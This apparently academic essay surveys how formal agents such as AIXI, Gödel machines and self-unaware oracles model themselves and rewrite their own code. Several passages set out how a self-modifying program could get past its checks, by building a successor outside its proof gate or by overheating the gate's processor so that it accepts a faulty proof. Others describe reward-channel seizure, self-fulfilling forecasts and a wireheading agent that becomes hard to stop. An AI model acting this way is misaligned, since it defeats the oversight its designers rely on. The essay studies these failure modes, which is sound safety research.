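An agent that has to learn its environment faces a different problem, because it never observes its own death. For example, it might start by giving equal probability to two environments that are identical except that one has a 10% chance of death in each cycle and the other is perfectly safe. After surviving 20 cycles, it will favour the safe one by about 8 to 1, even if it is in the dangerous one. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its actual path goes to zero with probability 1, whatever the true danger.

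AIXI's estimate of the danger can stay high for actions it doesn't take. If stepping off a cliff means certain death and staying put is safe, an AIXI that always stays put gets no evidence against the danger and may believe in it forever. It becomes sure that it is safe only by taking risks and surviving them.

So Bensinger's first charge fails as stated, because AIXI's hypotheses include its own death. But the probability it assigns to death may still be poorly calibrated. The missing probability comes from programs that stop printing, and those programs need not stop when an anvil would destroy AIXI's hardware. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the programs tend to stop when the agent would die. They suggest interpreting the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

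The interpretation of the gap can change what the agent does. In one example, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use carries a one-in-two chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half in the first cycle, a quarter in the second, and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the gap means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, and the agent chooses action 1. If the gap means ignorance, and the agent fills it with the worst available reward, which is 1 per cycle, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, and the agent chooses the dangerous action.

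### Inputs and upgrades

Bensinger's second charge was that AIXI cares about the world only as a source of rewards, and would rather seize the reward channel than earn its rewards. The specialist granted that AIXI might do this, and compared it to people taking drugs. But the problem comes from AIXI's goal, and an agent can have a different goal while keeping the boundary between itself and the world. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to any utility function over histories of actions and percepts that meets a continuity condition, with no reward signal. The agent's goals are still tied to what it does and perceives. Alex Mennen had earlier proposed a variant whose preferences concern what happens inside the environment program. Bensinger accepted that an agent outside the world could have preferences about the world.

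Such an agent would need to find the things it cares about in its model. Soares gives the example of a machine meant to make diamond, which is carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The machine's best model of the world is a program with no labelled atoms. An agent that modelled itself as part of the world would have the same difficulty. The second charge therefore applies to AIXI's reward signal, but hardly at all to modelling the world from outside.

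The specialist answered the charge about upgrades by saying that a chip able to compute the uncomputable doesn't need them, and that AIXI could still learn to improve the rest of the robot. This is true of AIXI, but it is little help to anyone building a machine. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, is limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle, and it needs roughly t × 2^l steps per cycle itself. With l at 1,000, that is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Anything engineers can build will be a much rougher approximation, and it would benefit greatly from a faster processor.

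An outside agent could learn this from experience. If its rewards rose after each of the last five upgrades, it can expect them to rise after the sixth, just as the laboratory program could choose a forecasting module on its record. It has more trouble with an upgrade unlike any it has seen. When it plans ahead, every later maximum in the formula stands for a choice by its present rule, so its plans cannot represent the agent choosing better after the upgrade. It could instead suppose that the environment will replace its commands with better ones, but to predict them, it would have to run the faster machine's reasoning on the slower machine. The third charge therefore holds for real machines, at least for upgrades with no track record.

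### The Heating Up game

Soares devised a game that isolates the physical effects an agent's input and output channels leave out. An agent faces a box of prizes. Action P takes one prize, for a reward of 1. Action X cracks the box open for a reward of 10, but requires the agent to reverse a hash, a calculation designed to take a great deal of computation. The box contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and the agent gets 0, whichever action it takes.

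| How the agent reaches its choice | Action | Heat | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a prize without trying the hash | P | Low | 1 |
| Works on the hash, gives up, takes a prize | P | High | 0 |
| Reverses the hash by brute force | X | High | 0 |
| Reverses the hash by some cheap method | X | Low | 10 |

The agent's hardware and the box determine whether the last row is possible. The game is difficult for AIXI because each action appears with two different rewards, and an environment program receives only the action, not how much calculation went into it. Soares concludes that no pairing of an agent with an environment of Hutter's kind represents the game.

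A defender can reply that the environment program can use probabilities. If the agent plays many times and X has given a reward of 10 on one occasion in five, X is worth 2 on average and is better than a P that reliably gives 1. The break-even point is one success in ten. A defender can also reply that the heat of any particular deterministic machine depends on the history so far, which an environment program can take as input. If a computer can predict the machine's heat, some program gives exactly the right rewards for that machine.

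Both replies explain how the machine could predict its rewards correctly, but not how it could choose well. Suppose a machine always works on the hash before it decides, and always overheats. The correct program for this machine gives a reward of 0 for both P and X. The machine can learn this perfectly and still see no way to do better, although a machine that grabbed a prize at once would get 1. Its mistake is in how it decides, but its model only lets it compare actions, not ways of choosing them. The environment it has learned is also specific to that machine, because the rewards would change if it planned differently. In Hutter's framework, the environment is supposed to be the same for every agent.

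Designers could make the game fit the framework again by adding a temperature reading to the agent's percepts and letting it send a command to stop calculating. But they would have to know beforehand that heat mattered, and the next side effect might be noise, power consumption or the time the agent takes to answer. This is the most serious objection to modelling from outside, because more data doesn't help.

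### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI's hypotheses treat its own actions as outside inputs rather than as something to predict. An obvious fix is to make AIXI predict its actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Others had usually assumed that this agent would fail, but had not proved it.

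Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's M to the whole record a₁e₁a₂e₂…, so a single program has to account for both actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, the agent adds it to the record and uses M to predict the next percept. A hypothesis that predicted the agent's past actions well gains weight, which makes those actions evidence about the world. If errors in the laboratory program's commands cluster on hot afternoons, a hypothesis that includes the chip can explain both the commands and the thermometer readings. Under AIXI, the hypothesis would gain no weight for explaining the commands.

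Joint models have a cost, which *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* makes explicit.

This 2026 paper defines the smallest joint model that predicts a given agent and environment. The model has no input for actions, so it predicts only what the agent and environment will actually do, whereas a model of the environment alone predicts what would follow any given action. Joint AIXI works around this limitation by treating each action it considers as if it had already seen itself take it.

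Wyeth and Hutter test the idea in a very simple environment, where the agent sends a bit and receives the same bit back as its reward. Ordinary AIXI handles this easily because one short program copies its input, and the probability of the whole series of percepts never falls below a bound set by that program's weight, however long the series gets. For joint AIXI, that probability falls to zero on some action sequences.

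The proof rests on a theorem about plain prediction. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider strings in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, while the odd bits can be anything. A person would soon learn to predict the even bits, but the paper shows that for some of these strings M never settles on the right predictions for them. The odd bits in such a string follow no computable rule, so no program prints the whole string, and the simple pattern in the even bits is not enough for M to predict them reliably.

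They also show that the failure disappears if one normalizes M, which means dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum so that they add up to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that M gives the correct bit a probability of 0.6 and the wrong bit 0.0006, which leaves 0.3994 missing. Normalization raises the probability of the correct bit to 0.999. The failure therefore comes almost entirely from the probability M assigns to no bit coming next, rather than from the probability it assigns to the wrong bit.

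Applying normalization to joint AIXI lets the agent learn any deterministic environment in Hutter's class that keeps producing percepts whatever the agent does. Whether this result extends to stochastic environments is an open question, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does. Normalization also removes the missing probability that stood for death, so a normalized agent would have to represent its death the way the specialist does, as a blank observation that never ends.

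The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI picks its own. In the copying environment, to maximize reward, an agent should send 1 every time. The record is then all 1s, which M learns easily. Nobody has shown whether joint AIXI would ever produce one of the sequences that defeat it.

An on-policy result, meaning one about the path the agent actually takes, would decide this. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove one in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, on the condition that the agent's joint hypotheses include the true combination of agent and environment. The agent's predictions then converge on the truth with probability 1 along its actual path. Joint AIXI probably doesn't meet this condition, because its choices seem too hard for any of its hypotheses to compute. Meulemans and colleagues meet it by enlarging the class of hypotheses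 with a device related to reflective oracles.

The condition is sufficient, but joint AIXI may not need it. There is not yet a proof that joint AIXI, when it chooses its own actions, learns to predict its percepts in every environment of Hutter's class, including those that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter would also like the convergence to be fast, as it is for AIXI. If joint AIXI does converge in all these environments, an agent can learn about a world that includes its own behaviour using only ordinary computable hypotheses. Otherwise, the agent needs hypotheses that can contain a reasoner as powerful as itself.

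An agent can accurately predict the results of the actions it takes and still choose badly. Meulemans and colleagues describe a "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from some fixed policy will bring zero reward forever. As long as the policy brings tolerable reward, AIXI never departs from it. Its predictions about the actions it takes all come true, but it never learns what reward other actions would have brought.

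## The case for separate rules when a program rewrites itself

AIXI's plans cannot represent a change to the rule it uses to choose actions. A program meant to improve itself has to consider such changes, and one option is a formal procedure that it uses only for rewriting its own code. The main reason to make this procedure strict is that bad rewrites can be hard to undo. If the laboratory program shuts down the wrong rack, it can detect the error and restart the rack, but if it deletes its error-detection code, it may never discover the mistake. Steunebrink warned in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, that an agent modifying its own software must be very sure of what it is doing, because there may be no way back.

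Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose research group included Steunebrink, proposed the best-known procedure of this kind in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine may rewrite any of its software, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

The machine's software has two parts that run side by side. One interacts with the environment and can be any learning program, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. The machine's programs and data form one string of bits, s, which changes in discrete cycles. The software is part of this string and can read it.

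Proofs start from axioms. Hardware axioms describe how s changes from one cycle to the next. For example, one might state that the instruction pointer, which shows where the next instruction is, goes up by one each cycle unless a jump is due. Environment axioms restrict how the outside world can respond to the machine's outputs, and may do so by giving a set of possible probability distributions. Other axioms cover rewards and costs, arithmetic and probability, the initial contents of s, and the utility function. The standard utility function is the expected total reward from the present until the end of the machine's life at time T:

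u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

The initial program contains axioms that describe the whole program, including the axioms themselves. Schmidhuber points out that this circularity is not a problem, since a program can include code that prints the whole program.

The searcher tries short programs that write proofs. These programs can change a proof only through six instructions, which add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, delete an earlier theorem to free memory, propose a rewriting program, record an observation of the machine's own memory, or check whether the proof has reached its goal. The searcher divides its time among the programs according to their prior probability P. If a program needs f steps to produce a proof, the search takes roughly f/P steps. For a 100-bit program with P = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the search is slower by a factor of about 10³⁰. This factor doesn't grow with the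 difficulty of the problem, and the machine may later find a provable way to reduce it, but it must use the slow search until then.

The goal is a target theorem about a single bit, the switchbit:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

In words, running the proposed rewriting program at time t₁ has higher expected utility than keeping the present software. If the machine proves this before t₁, it sets the switchbit to 1 and hands control to the rewriting program. That program can then change everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the input.

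### Why the machine does not settle for a small improvement

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rules out the possibility that the machine takes a modest improvement and misses a much better one. The target theorem compares making a rewrite now with leaving the software alone. If the machine leaves its software alone, its proof search continues, so the utility of waiting already includes any better rewrite that the search would find later.

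Suppose a machine has a million cycles left and earns one point per job. A job now takes 100 cycles. Rewrite A cuts this to 50 but deletes the proof searcher, so the machine earns 20,000 points in total. If the machine waits instead, its searcher will find a 20-cycle method after 100,000 cycles. It earns 1,000 points before then and 45,000 afterwards, and this total of 46,000 beats A. Rewrite B also cuts a job to 50 cycles but keeps the searcher, which still finds the 20-cycle method after 100,000 cycles. B earns 2,000 points before then and 45,000 afterwards, and this total of 47,000 beats waiting. The machine doesn't have to calculate these totals, because it only needs to prove which is larger.

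Schmidhuber concludes that a proof of the target theorem covers every later rewrite that the current one makes possible, so the machine needs no separate level of rules for changing how it changes itself. But to approve a successor, the machine has to prove something about the rewrites that the successor will make based on the successor's own proofs, and it may run into the Löbian obstacle when it tries.

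The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but strictly the argument needs more, because consistent axioms can still be false and prove a false inequality. The machine may also never rewrite itself. *AI reflection problem*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers a machine that can get the maximum reward by pressing a lever and can easily prove that it should switch to pressing it forever. But if the best strategy is uncomputable, or the axioms are too weak to prove that any strategy is best, a commenter saw no reason why the search should ever end. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful.

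### Axioms about the machine's own hardware

The Gödel machine is a mixed case for naturalistic reflection. It describes its own instruction pointer in the same logical language as the outside world, so a single proof can use both descriptions. It can also plan new hardware. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a lifetime of 100 years proves that it should spend 10 of them building a faster computer. In this respect it goes further than AIXI, which starts with no description of its hardware. But the Gödel machine's description of itself consists of axioms, which it treats as true.

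Suppose the initial program includes a routine that finds and corrects flipped bits, while the axioms state that a memory cell keeps its bit until an instruction changes it. Under these axioms, the routine takes up time and never corrects anything. A short proof could show that deleting it raises expected utility, and the machine, following its procedure exactly, would then delete its protection against the hot chip.

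The machine can make observations that contradict such an axiom. One of the six instructions reads part of s, after checking that reading won't change those bits, and adds the result to the proof as a theorem with a time label. Suppose the machine has deduced that a certain cell holds 0, but heat has flipped the bit and the instruction reads 1. The proof can then contain both statements. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove the target theorem for any rewrite it considers, and the evidence wouldn't make it doubt its axiom.

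Schmidhuber saw part of this problem. He noted that all physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic Gödel machine should assign probabilities to its theorems instead of treating them as certain. Its axioms could then allow a range of failure rates for the memory, and each observed error would shift probability towards the higher rates. But evidence could change the machine's beliefs only as far as the axioms permitted. If they allowed only constant failure rates, for example, the machine could never learn that failures depend on temperature.

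Every learner has some limit of this kind, including AIXI, which considers only computable environments. A designer could give a Gödel machine equally broad hypotheses about its own hardware. But the machine can't prove anything about a program without fairly definite facts about what its instructions do, so broader hypotheses would let it prove fewer rewrites useful.

The machine may also replace its axioms. Schmidhuber's example is adding theorems that already follow from them, to save time. For any other replacement, the machine must prove from the old axioms that the change is useful, so a machine that is certain its memory never fails has little chance of proving that it should adopt an axiom about memory failures. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by making the axioms and the utility function read-only in a construction that it presents as equivalent to the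 Gödel machine.

### What Steunebrink built

By October 2013 Steunebrink had built a platform for a Gödel machine but not the complete machine. The design had a Solver for ordinary tasks, a Searcher for finding rewrites, and a Scheduler to divide time between them. The Searcher could read and change all three. These parts were to run on Sleight, a virtual machine whose programs can inspect and alter their own code, variables and call stack (the record of which procedures are waiting for others to finish). Sleight splits its work into tiny blocks and can interrupt a program between any two of them. On an average desktop computer, this gave a program about 50 million chances a second to inspect itself.

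Steunebrink considered the technical problem of inspecting the system at any time solved. The system still needed a formal description of how its own instructions behave, which it would use in proofs about itself. He thought Löb's theorem might cause trouble, and wondered how well theorem provers would handle a running program that contained the prover. Such tools are usually designed on the assumption that the subject of a proof does not change.

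Sleight also has a protected layer, the virtual machine. A program can rewrite everything except the virtual machine's own code. It can easily cripple itself, but it cannot crash the virtual machine, which makes experiments safer. Steunebrink was also working on AERA, a system meant to grow through experience, because he doubted that anyone could write one ultimate algorithm and then just wait. He thought developers might have to teach, test and correct such systems over a long time.

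### A fixed program that rewrites another

A commenter on *AI reflection problem* asked why the whole machine needs to be able to change, and proposed a simpler design. A program O acts in the world, and at first does nothing. A second program, M, has a prior and a utility function and works through all possible proofs, but the design gives it no way to rewrite itself. When M proves that some program O′ has higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with O′. If it proves that the current O is optimal, it stops.

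The commenter argued that keeping M fixed loses little. A slow M might take a century to find the first good rewrite of itself, but it could use that century to find an O that is good at improving its own code. M would also find many easy ways to speed up O without proving anything about its own proofs, so Löb's theorem would not get in the way. A fixed M also makes the design easier for a person to check.

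The commenter also pointed out a flaw that the design shares with AIXI. M treats programs as if they were outside the universe, so O could accidentally destroy M's hardware or its own. In the laboratory, M might prove that a new O will finish more jobs by running every processor at full speed. If one of those processors runs M, the heat can corrupt M's next proof. M's calculation omits this risk because its model of the laboratory doesn't include M itself.

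Another commenter asked whether any solution would force M to reason about itself, including the effects of O modifying it. A general solution seems to require this. Engineers could remove this particular danger without giving M a model of itself by putting M on a separate, well-cooled machine that O cannot reach. But they would have to think of the ways O might reach M, and O may have been chosen because it finds methods they would not think of.

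In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) argues that any self-modifying system needs a part that stays unmodified, at least during the change. According to Perrier, a Gödel machine keeps its standard for proving that a change is beneficial fixed. Schmidhuber would object that a successful rewrite can replace even the proof searcher. Both can be right, because the old standard has to approve the new one before being replaced. Unlike the Gödel machine's proof searcher, M is never replaced.

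### Levels of interpretation in 3-Lisp

Programming-language researchers had worked on layered systems like this two decades before the Gödel machine. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) set out to build a system that could reason about its own inferential processes. He produced 3-Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp.

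An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Most languages hide the interpreter from the user, but 3-Lisp makes its interpreter available as another 3-Lisp program. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1984) explains that a user's program runs at level 0, its interpreter at level 1, the interpreter of that interpreter at level 2, and so on without end. A program at level 0 can have some of its own code run at level 1, where that code can inspect and change the expression the interpreter is working on, what the variables stand for, and what the interpreter will do next.

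A finite computer can run this infinite tower because almost all the levels only run the standard interpreter. The computer can skip those and work directly at the lowest level. When a program accesses its interpreter, the computer constructs the state that the next level up would have been in and continues from there. Steunebrink's Sleight uses a similar method, replacing the tower with one interpreter and a stack of saved states, which he called a "reflective bungalow".

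In 3-Lisp, the user can define a command called QUIT that ends the interpreter running it. If the user types it at level 1, a prompt from level 2 appears, and the user can then start level 1 again. So a 3-Lisp program can destroy the interpreter it runs on and something is always left to take over, which is not true of M if O burns out its processor.

3-Lisp's description of itself covers variables and the order of operations in a computation that runs without errors. It leaves out how the system handles errors, stores data, and carries out input and output. Des Rivières notes that a different account could include these things, but it would still describe the language. Each step up the tower reaches another interpreter, not hardware such as a memory chip.

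### Changes that need a certificate

Languages like 3-Lisp were hard to reason about because the meaning of a program could change while it ran. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) cites Mitchell Wand's result that, in one such setting where programs have full access to the interpreter's level, two programs are provably interchangeable only if they are identical apart from variable names. Researchers largely retreated to more limited ways for programs to change programs. Amin argues that it is time to go back, because proof checkers are now practical and language models can propose changes along with proofs.

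Amin's scheme has a system to change, a proposer, and a gate that checks the evidence for each change. Only the gate has to be trustworthy, so the proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program. In the main example, the system is a tower of interpreters and the evidence is a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proof must show that the change is a conservative extension, which roughly means programs that already worked still give the same results.

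One change lets a number act as a function that multiplies. The expression (2 3 4), which ordinary Lisp would reject because 2 is not a function, now gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate accepts this change. Another change would double every numerical result, so (+ 1 2) would give 6. No proof of conservative extension exists for this change, so the gate rejects it. Each gate's rules can also be changed, but only through the gate one level up.

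Amin's example requires a proof that a change preserves old behaviour, whereas the Gödel machine requires a proof that the change is useful. A proof of preservation should be much easier to find, since it doesn't involve the environment or the machine's future. But the rule also preserves old mistakes. If the original interpreter added two numbers wrongly, a correction would change an existing result, so the rule would forbid it. Amin's framework allows other rules, so a designer could choose one that permits corrections, but would then have to specify what counts as correct.

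Nobody can prove much about many changes to a learning system, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on tests. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) keep a formal rule for accepting changes but allow statistical evidence in place of proof. The designer sets a limit, say 5%, on the probability of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement, and the system divides this among its attempts. Under one of their schedules, attempt k gets 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and about 0.05% for the tenth. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts the system makes.

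Later attempts need more evidence. Suppose a change raises the average score by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the designer wants a 90% chance of accepting it. By Wu and colleagues' formula for a simple test, about 59,000 paired comparisons are enough on the first attempt and about 92,000 on the tenth. Without such a test, mistakes are common. In one of their experiments, a system adopted any change that did better on a quick trial of eight pairs. Over 40 rounds, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that brought no improvement.

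This guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's because it concerns a fixed score and doesn't compare a change with what the search might find if the system waited. The system also cannot rewrite the code that runs the tests, controls access to the test data, and tracks the error budget. Wu and colleagues call this code a "protected verification layer", and their guarantee assumes that it runs correctly. The layer has the same role as M in the LessWrong design.

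### What gets past the gate

Separate rules are most useful when the source of a change is unreliable. A checker can be small enough for people to examine closely, and it can reject a bad proposal from a language model without anyone having to understand the model. This is an advantage over having the whole system evaluate its next version, but it applies only to changes that go through the checker.

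A program can also change what it will become by acting on the world. A Gödel machine needs a proof before it overwrites its code, but the part of it that deals with the environment can act without one. If that part can order a computer and load a new agent onto it, the machine can in effect replace itself without a proof. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* noticed this odd difference between the successors a Gödel machine would create by rewriting itself and those it would build in other ways.

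The same dispute arose over *Making decisions in a real computer*, a post that argues for separate decisions about which program should be in control. Its example is a computer that sends 10 billion bits and can execute 300 billion instructions each second. That leaves 30 instructions per bit, far too few to work out the expected utility of sending a 0 or a 1. The post proposes that the computer instead estimate the utility of giving each program control of the network. A commenter objected that these decisions can't be clearly separated from ordinary ones, because a program following the ordinary rules might build a successor or indirectly change its own code. The reply was that a sufficiently capable higher level would give control only to programs that respected its decisions.

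The reply works only if the higher level can predict what those programs will do, including to the machine it runs on, so it needs to treat its own hardware as part of the world. For example, a gate can accept a correct proof that a new scheduler meets its specification, and the scheduler can then send the gate's processor enough work to overheat it. The overheating might then cause the gate to accept a faulty proof that it would otherwise have rejected.

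## The case for a machine that leaves itself out of its plans

A scheduler might overheat its gate's processor by accident. A more capable one could do it deliberately if its world model included which processor ran the gate and the fact that the gate might one day replace the scheduler. This suggests that leaving a program out of its own world model could be a safety feature. A program that doesn't represent itself as a physical thing cannot set out to protect itself, copy itself or disable whatever might replace it.

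### An oracle with no concept of "me"

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued for this kind of ignorance in an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its designers would hide parts of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet, and train the oracle to fill in the gaps. This would give it a model of the world in which its computer had no special status. If the computer were in Mexico, the model might include news stories about an AI project on a supercomputer there, but nothing would mark the project as "me".

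The oracle could not take a request in the ordinary way, because it would not represent itself as having inputs or outputs. Its operators would search its model instead. They might ask for the most probable course of events in which someone finds a cure for cancer within ten years. If the answer described a scientist combining two therapies, they could try the combination themselves. The answer might leave out something important, such as the cure starting a plague, so they would also ask about side effects and check that the scenario was not extremely improbable.

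Byrnes thought that such a system could not manipulate people or try to preserve itself, because it would not know that its outputs affect the world. To know that, it would need to know both what it is doing, such as writing a 0 to a register, and what happened as a result, such as the programmers seeing the 0 and changing their plans. Keeping the consequences out of the data would be very hard, since a successful oracle would be widely reported in the news. So Byrnes proposed withholding the facts about what the system is doing, by separating the variables that describe the computation from those that describe the world.

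The oracle could still help to improve its own design. Its operators would describe it in the third person and ask how scientists might improve a machine of that type. This would even fit the wording of Yudkowsky's 2008 principle, because the oracle would treat its own transistors like any others. But it would lack a bridge hypothesis about which transistors are running it. Without one, the laboratory program could not work out which of its own calculations to distrust after a hot afternoon.

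Commenters mostly doubted that anyone could build such an oracle. One agreed that it would probably be safe, but pointed out that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a good predictor might well learn this. The commenter saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would. Byrnes conceded that he had been wrong to give Solomonoff induction as an example of self-unawareness, because it selects a predictive program and it is not obvious whether that program would have a concept of itself.

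Information can also leak through the hardware. Byrnes gave the example of a bug that makes results depend on the timing of operations. The hot chip could be another example. If heavy work heats the chip and the heat corrupts stored data, the errors carry information about how hard the system has been working, and a system built to find patterns may detect the link.

Another commenter objected that evolution has no knowledge of itself, yet seems to preserve itself and become more efficient. The comparison is loose, but it shows that a process can look self-preserving without a self-model if something keeps selecting for what lasts.

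About two weeks later, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary". He now thought it might make the oracle worse at modelling the world, since it is useful to know how one came to believe something. He relied instead on people fixing the training data in advance, freezing the model after training, and asking it only about imaginary worlds without advanced AI. He later added that he was no longer excited about this approach either. The leading laboratories have since taken a different approach, training their models partly by reinforcement learning and deploying them as agents.

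### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle can do harm just by answering questions if people act on its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the run that makes it fail. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) warns that scoring oracles on accuracy gives them an incentive to make the world more predictable through their answers.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor with no special awareness of itself would not look for self-fulfilling forecasts. He contrasted it with a stock analyst who is about to write that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. The analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, making the forecast wrong. To avoid this, the analyst looks for a fixed point, which is a column c such that w(c) = c, where w(c) is what happens if c is published. Finding one takes an extra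 step, and Maxwell saw no reason for a program built only to predict to take it. The program may know about a machine that makes forecasts, but it cannot use its own next forecast as data before making it.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that training favours simple models. A predictor with a separate model of itself stores the same information in both the machinery that makes its predictions and its picture of the world. A simpler predictor would use the same machinery for both, and so would identify with its model of itself. Maxwell answered that a file-compression program has no special ability to compress its own source code. Lukas Finnveden thought the outcome depends on the training data. If training scores the predictor on events that its own forecasts have influenced, it will favour versions that find fixed points. Training probably won't favour those versions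 if the data come from events the predictor could not affect and the model is then frozen.

One commenter on Maxwell's post described a predictor that drifts to a fixed point without any model of itself. It forecasts one of two outcomes, A or B. When it forecasts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it forecasts B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that A has a fixed chance of happening, estimates that chance from past rounds, and randomly forecasts A with that probability. If it forecasts A half the time, A happens in 49.5% of rounds. Once its estimate falls to 49.5%, A happens in about 49% of rounds, and the decline continues until the predictor almost always forecasts B. If A is a calm market and B is a panic, the predictor's forecasts eventually cause a panic, even though it only matches them to the record.

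Maxwell came to a similar view in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (2019). Suppose a predictor's model of the world leaves out the predictor itself but includes a second predictor that is always right. The first predictor forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it seems plausible. In the story, an important official consults the second predictor and acts on its forecast. A draft in which that forecast turns out wrong looks implausible, so the first predictor changes the forecast to match events. But the new forecast changes what the official does, so the events need revising too. The revisions may stop only at a fixed point, where the forecast matches the events that follow from it.

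As a remedy, Maxwell suggested asking what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast and any forecasts from similar machines. This could help whether or not the predictor modeled itself.

### Dualism as a fuse

A reader of Bensinger's essays suggested that an agent's blind spot about itself could act as a fuse. An overambitious AI looking for more computing power would find its own hardware, start to reprogram it without recognizing it, and destroy itself. The reader also suggested using the blind spot to develop AI in stages. People would ask the AI to design a better version of itself, switch it off, check the design and build the new version. An AI that did not think of itself as a machine should be easier to switch off.

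An electrical fuse is useful because engineers know what current will melt it, but nobody knows when an AI of this kind would wreck itself or what it would do first. It might take over a thousand other computers before it reached its own. Bensinger similarly replied that he did not understand such agents' mistakes well enough to predict them and "stay two steps ahead". He thought that by the time anyone understood them that well, they might have built an agent without the blind spot.

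His objection that such an agent cannot judge upgrades to its own mind also counts against developing one in stages, because its programmers would have to do most of the work and would slow down as they reached the limits of their understanding. Byrnes's third-person question is a partial answer, because an AI can help redesign a type of machine without knowing that it is one. People would still have to check and install each design.

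Bensinger mainly worried that these designs would never become generally intelligent, so careful researchers would waste years on them while someone less careful built something that worked. Yudkowsky also worried about the less careful approach, and gave the example of Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's early program that revised its own rules of thumb. He feared that a more powerful program like it would modify itself haphazardly and have no stable properties anyone could specify. He wanted a cleaner design, and thought it had to include the system's model of how it works, because the system would use that model to change itself.

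### Three ways to value a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, makes the effect of leaving oneself out more precise. An agent that is considering a new policy or utility function has to predict who will choose its later actions, and decide which goals to judge the results by. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they value an action a after a history h:

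- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, πₜ₊₁)]

Here h′ is the history after the action and the percept that follows, uₜ is the present utility function and uₜ₊₁ is the one the action installs. V is the value of everything after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The policy π is the one the agent is evaluating, and πₜ₊₁ is the one it will follow after the action. The hedonistic agent judges each later step by the goals it will have then. The other two agents judge the whole future by their present goals, but of those two, only the realistic agent takes into account that a rewrite will change what it does.

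In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for making legal moves and winning. A bug lets it replace its utility function with the instruction "return 1", which gives every outcome the highest possible score.

For illustration, suppose γ is 0.9, so that a steady score of x per move is worth x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x, and suppose the agent now averages 0.6 per move. It can make the rewrite in the same step as a good move, but afterwards it has no reason to play well and averages 0.1 by its original standard.

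| Agent | Whose later moves it predicts | Goals it judges by | Value of keeping its goals | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Present policy's | Future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present policy's | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Future policy's | Present | 6 | 1.5 |

The realistic agent values the rewrite at 1.5, which is 0.6 for the present move plus 0.9 × 1 for all the poor moves after it. The rewrite's actual value to the designers is also 1.5, whichever agent makes it.

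The hedonistic agent makes the rewrite whether or not it foresees how badly it will play afterward. Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing "return 1" is an optimal policy for it. They say that in the worst case, the agent will care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score after the rewrite, which could make it hard to stop.

The ignorant agent sees no difference between making the rewrite and leaving its goals alone, so it might do either. Agents designed with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense, so the ignorant agent is the closest formal match to the fuse. A small reward would be enough to make it choose the rewrite. In LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent is offered a very large reward for making itself unable to act again. If doing nothing scores 0 from then on, the realistic chess agent should accept only a reward worth more than 6.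 The ignorant agent would accept 0.01, because it expects to keep winning at chess as well.

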